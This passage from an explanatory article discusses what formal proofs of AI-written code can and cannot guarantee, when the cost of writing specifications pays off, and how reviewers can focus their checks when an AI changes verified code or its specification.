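| Is it fast enough? | Partly. A proof can limit the steps, but not the seconds on a real machine |
| Are these the right requirements? | No, though tests and counterexamples help |
| Has anyone forgotten a requirement? | No |
| Will users understand the feature? | No |
| Will other engineers be able to change the code? | No |
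| Should the company build this at all? | No |

A formal proof could have shown that the AI-written mail fix from Newman and colleagues' interviews solved the reported problem. It would have caught the regression only if the specification also required everyone else's view of their mail to stay the same. A large existing specification might well include that requirement, but a one-line request to fix a bug wouldn't.

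Some requirements also involve a choice about values. De Moura mentions medical devices and voting systems, where people may disagree about what "correct" means. He points out that a public specification at least makes the choice visible, which is better than leaving it hidden in code. Miranda doubts that people can hand this work to a machine, because knowing what humans want may depend on being human.

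Reviewers also learn how the system works. If nobody reads the code, the team may depend on an AI for every later change. This dependence matters less while the AI and the proofs keep working, but someone still needs to understand the design when the requirements change.

### Where the exchange pays

Verification has traditionally been hard to sell. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* describes going back to potential clients with a proposal for a project that takes "four times as much time and eight times as much money", after which most don't call back. Clients have to pay for specifications, proofs and training before they see any benefit. AI makes the proofs much cheaper, but people still have to settle the specification at the start.

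Suppose a team needs 20 hours to write and check a specification, which then saves 2 hours of review each time an AI rewrites the code. The team breaks even after ten rewrites, not counting the bugs it avoids. This could be worthwhile for a compression library that people will use for twenty years, but it would be a waste of time for a prototype that the team will throw away next week.

De Moura's list of software to verify first includes cryptography, data structures, storage engines, parsers and compilers. These have fairly stable requirements, and a bug in any of them can affect millions of people. The specification can also be much simpler than the code. For a database, it might be that a crash during a write never corrupts stored data. A proof can cover every moment at which a crash could happen, while testers can try only some of them. Parsers also suit verification because public standards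 define the formats. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system that turned such standards into verified parsers for 20 network formats.

When a team is designing a website's layout or a new feature that customers haven't tried yet, it is still discovering most of the requirements, so it makes more sense to let people use the software and report what they dislike. Between these extremes, partial specifications can still help. In Lahiri's account, conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. The program checked the conditions as it ran, so no proof was needed.

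Livshits recommends formally verifying selected parts of a system and using types and property-based tests for the rest. A team that works this way could also vary its reviews according to what the AI changed. If an AI changes verified code but not the specification, and the proofs still pass, a reviewer can concentrate on speed, outside dependencies and readability. If the AI changes the specification, someone should read every word of the change, because deleting a single condition can leave all the proofs valid even though the program is wrong.
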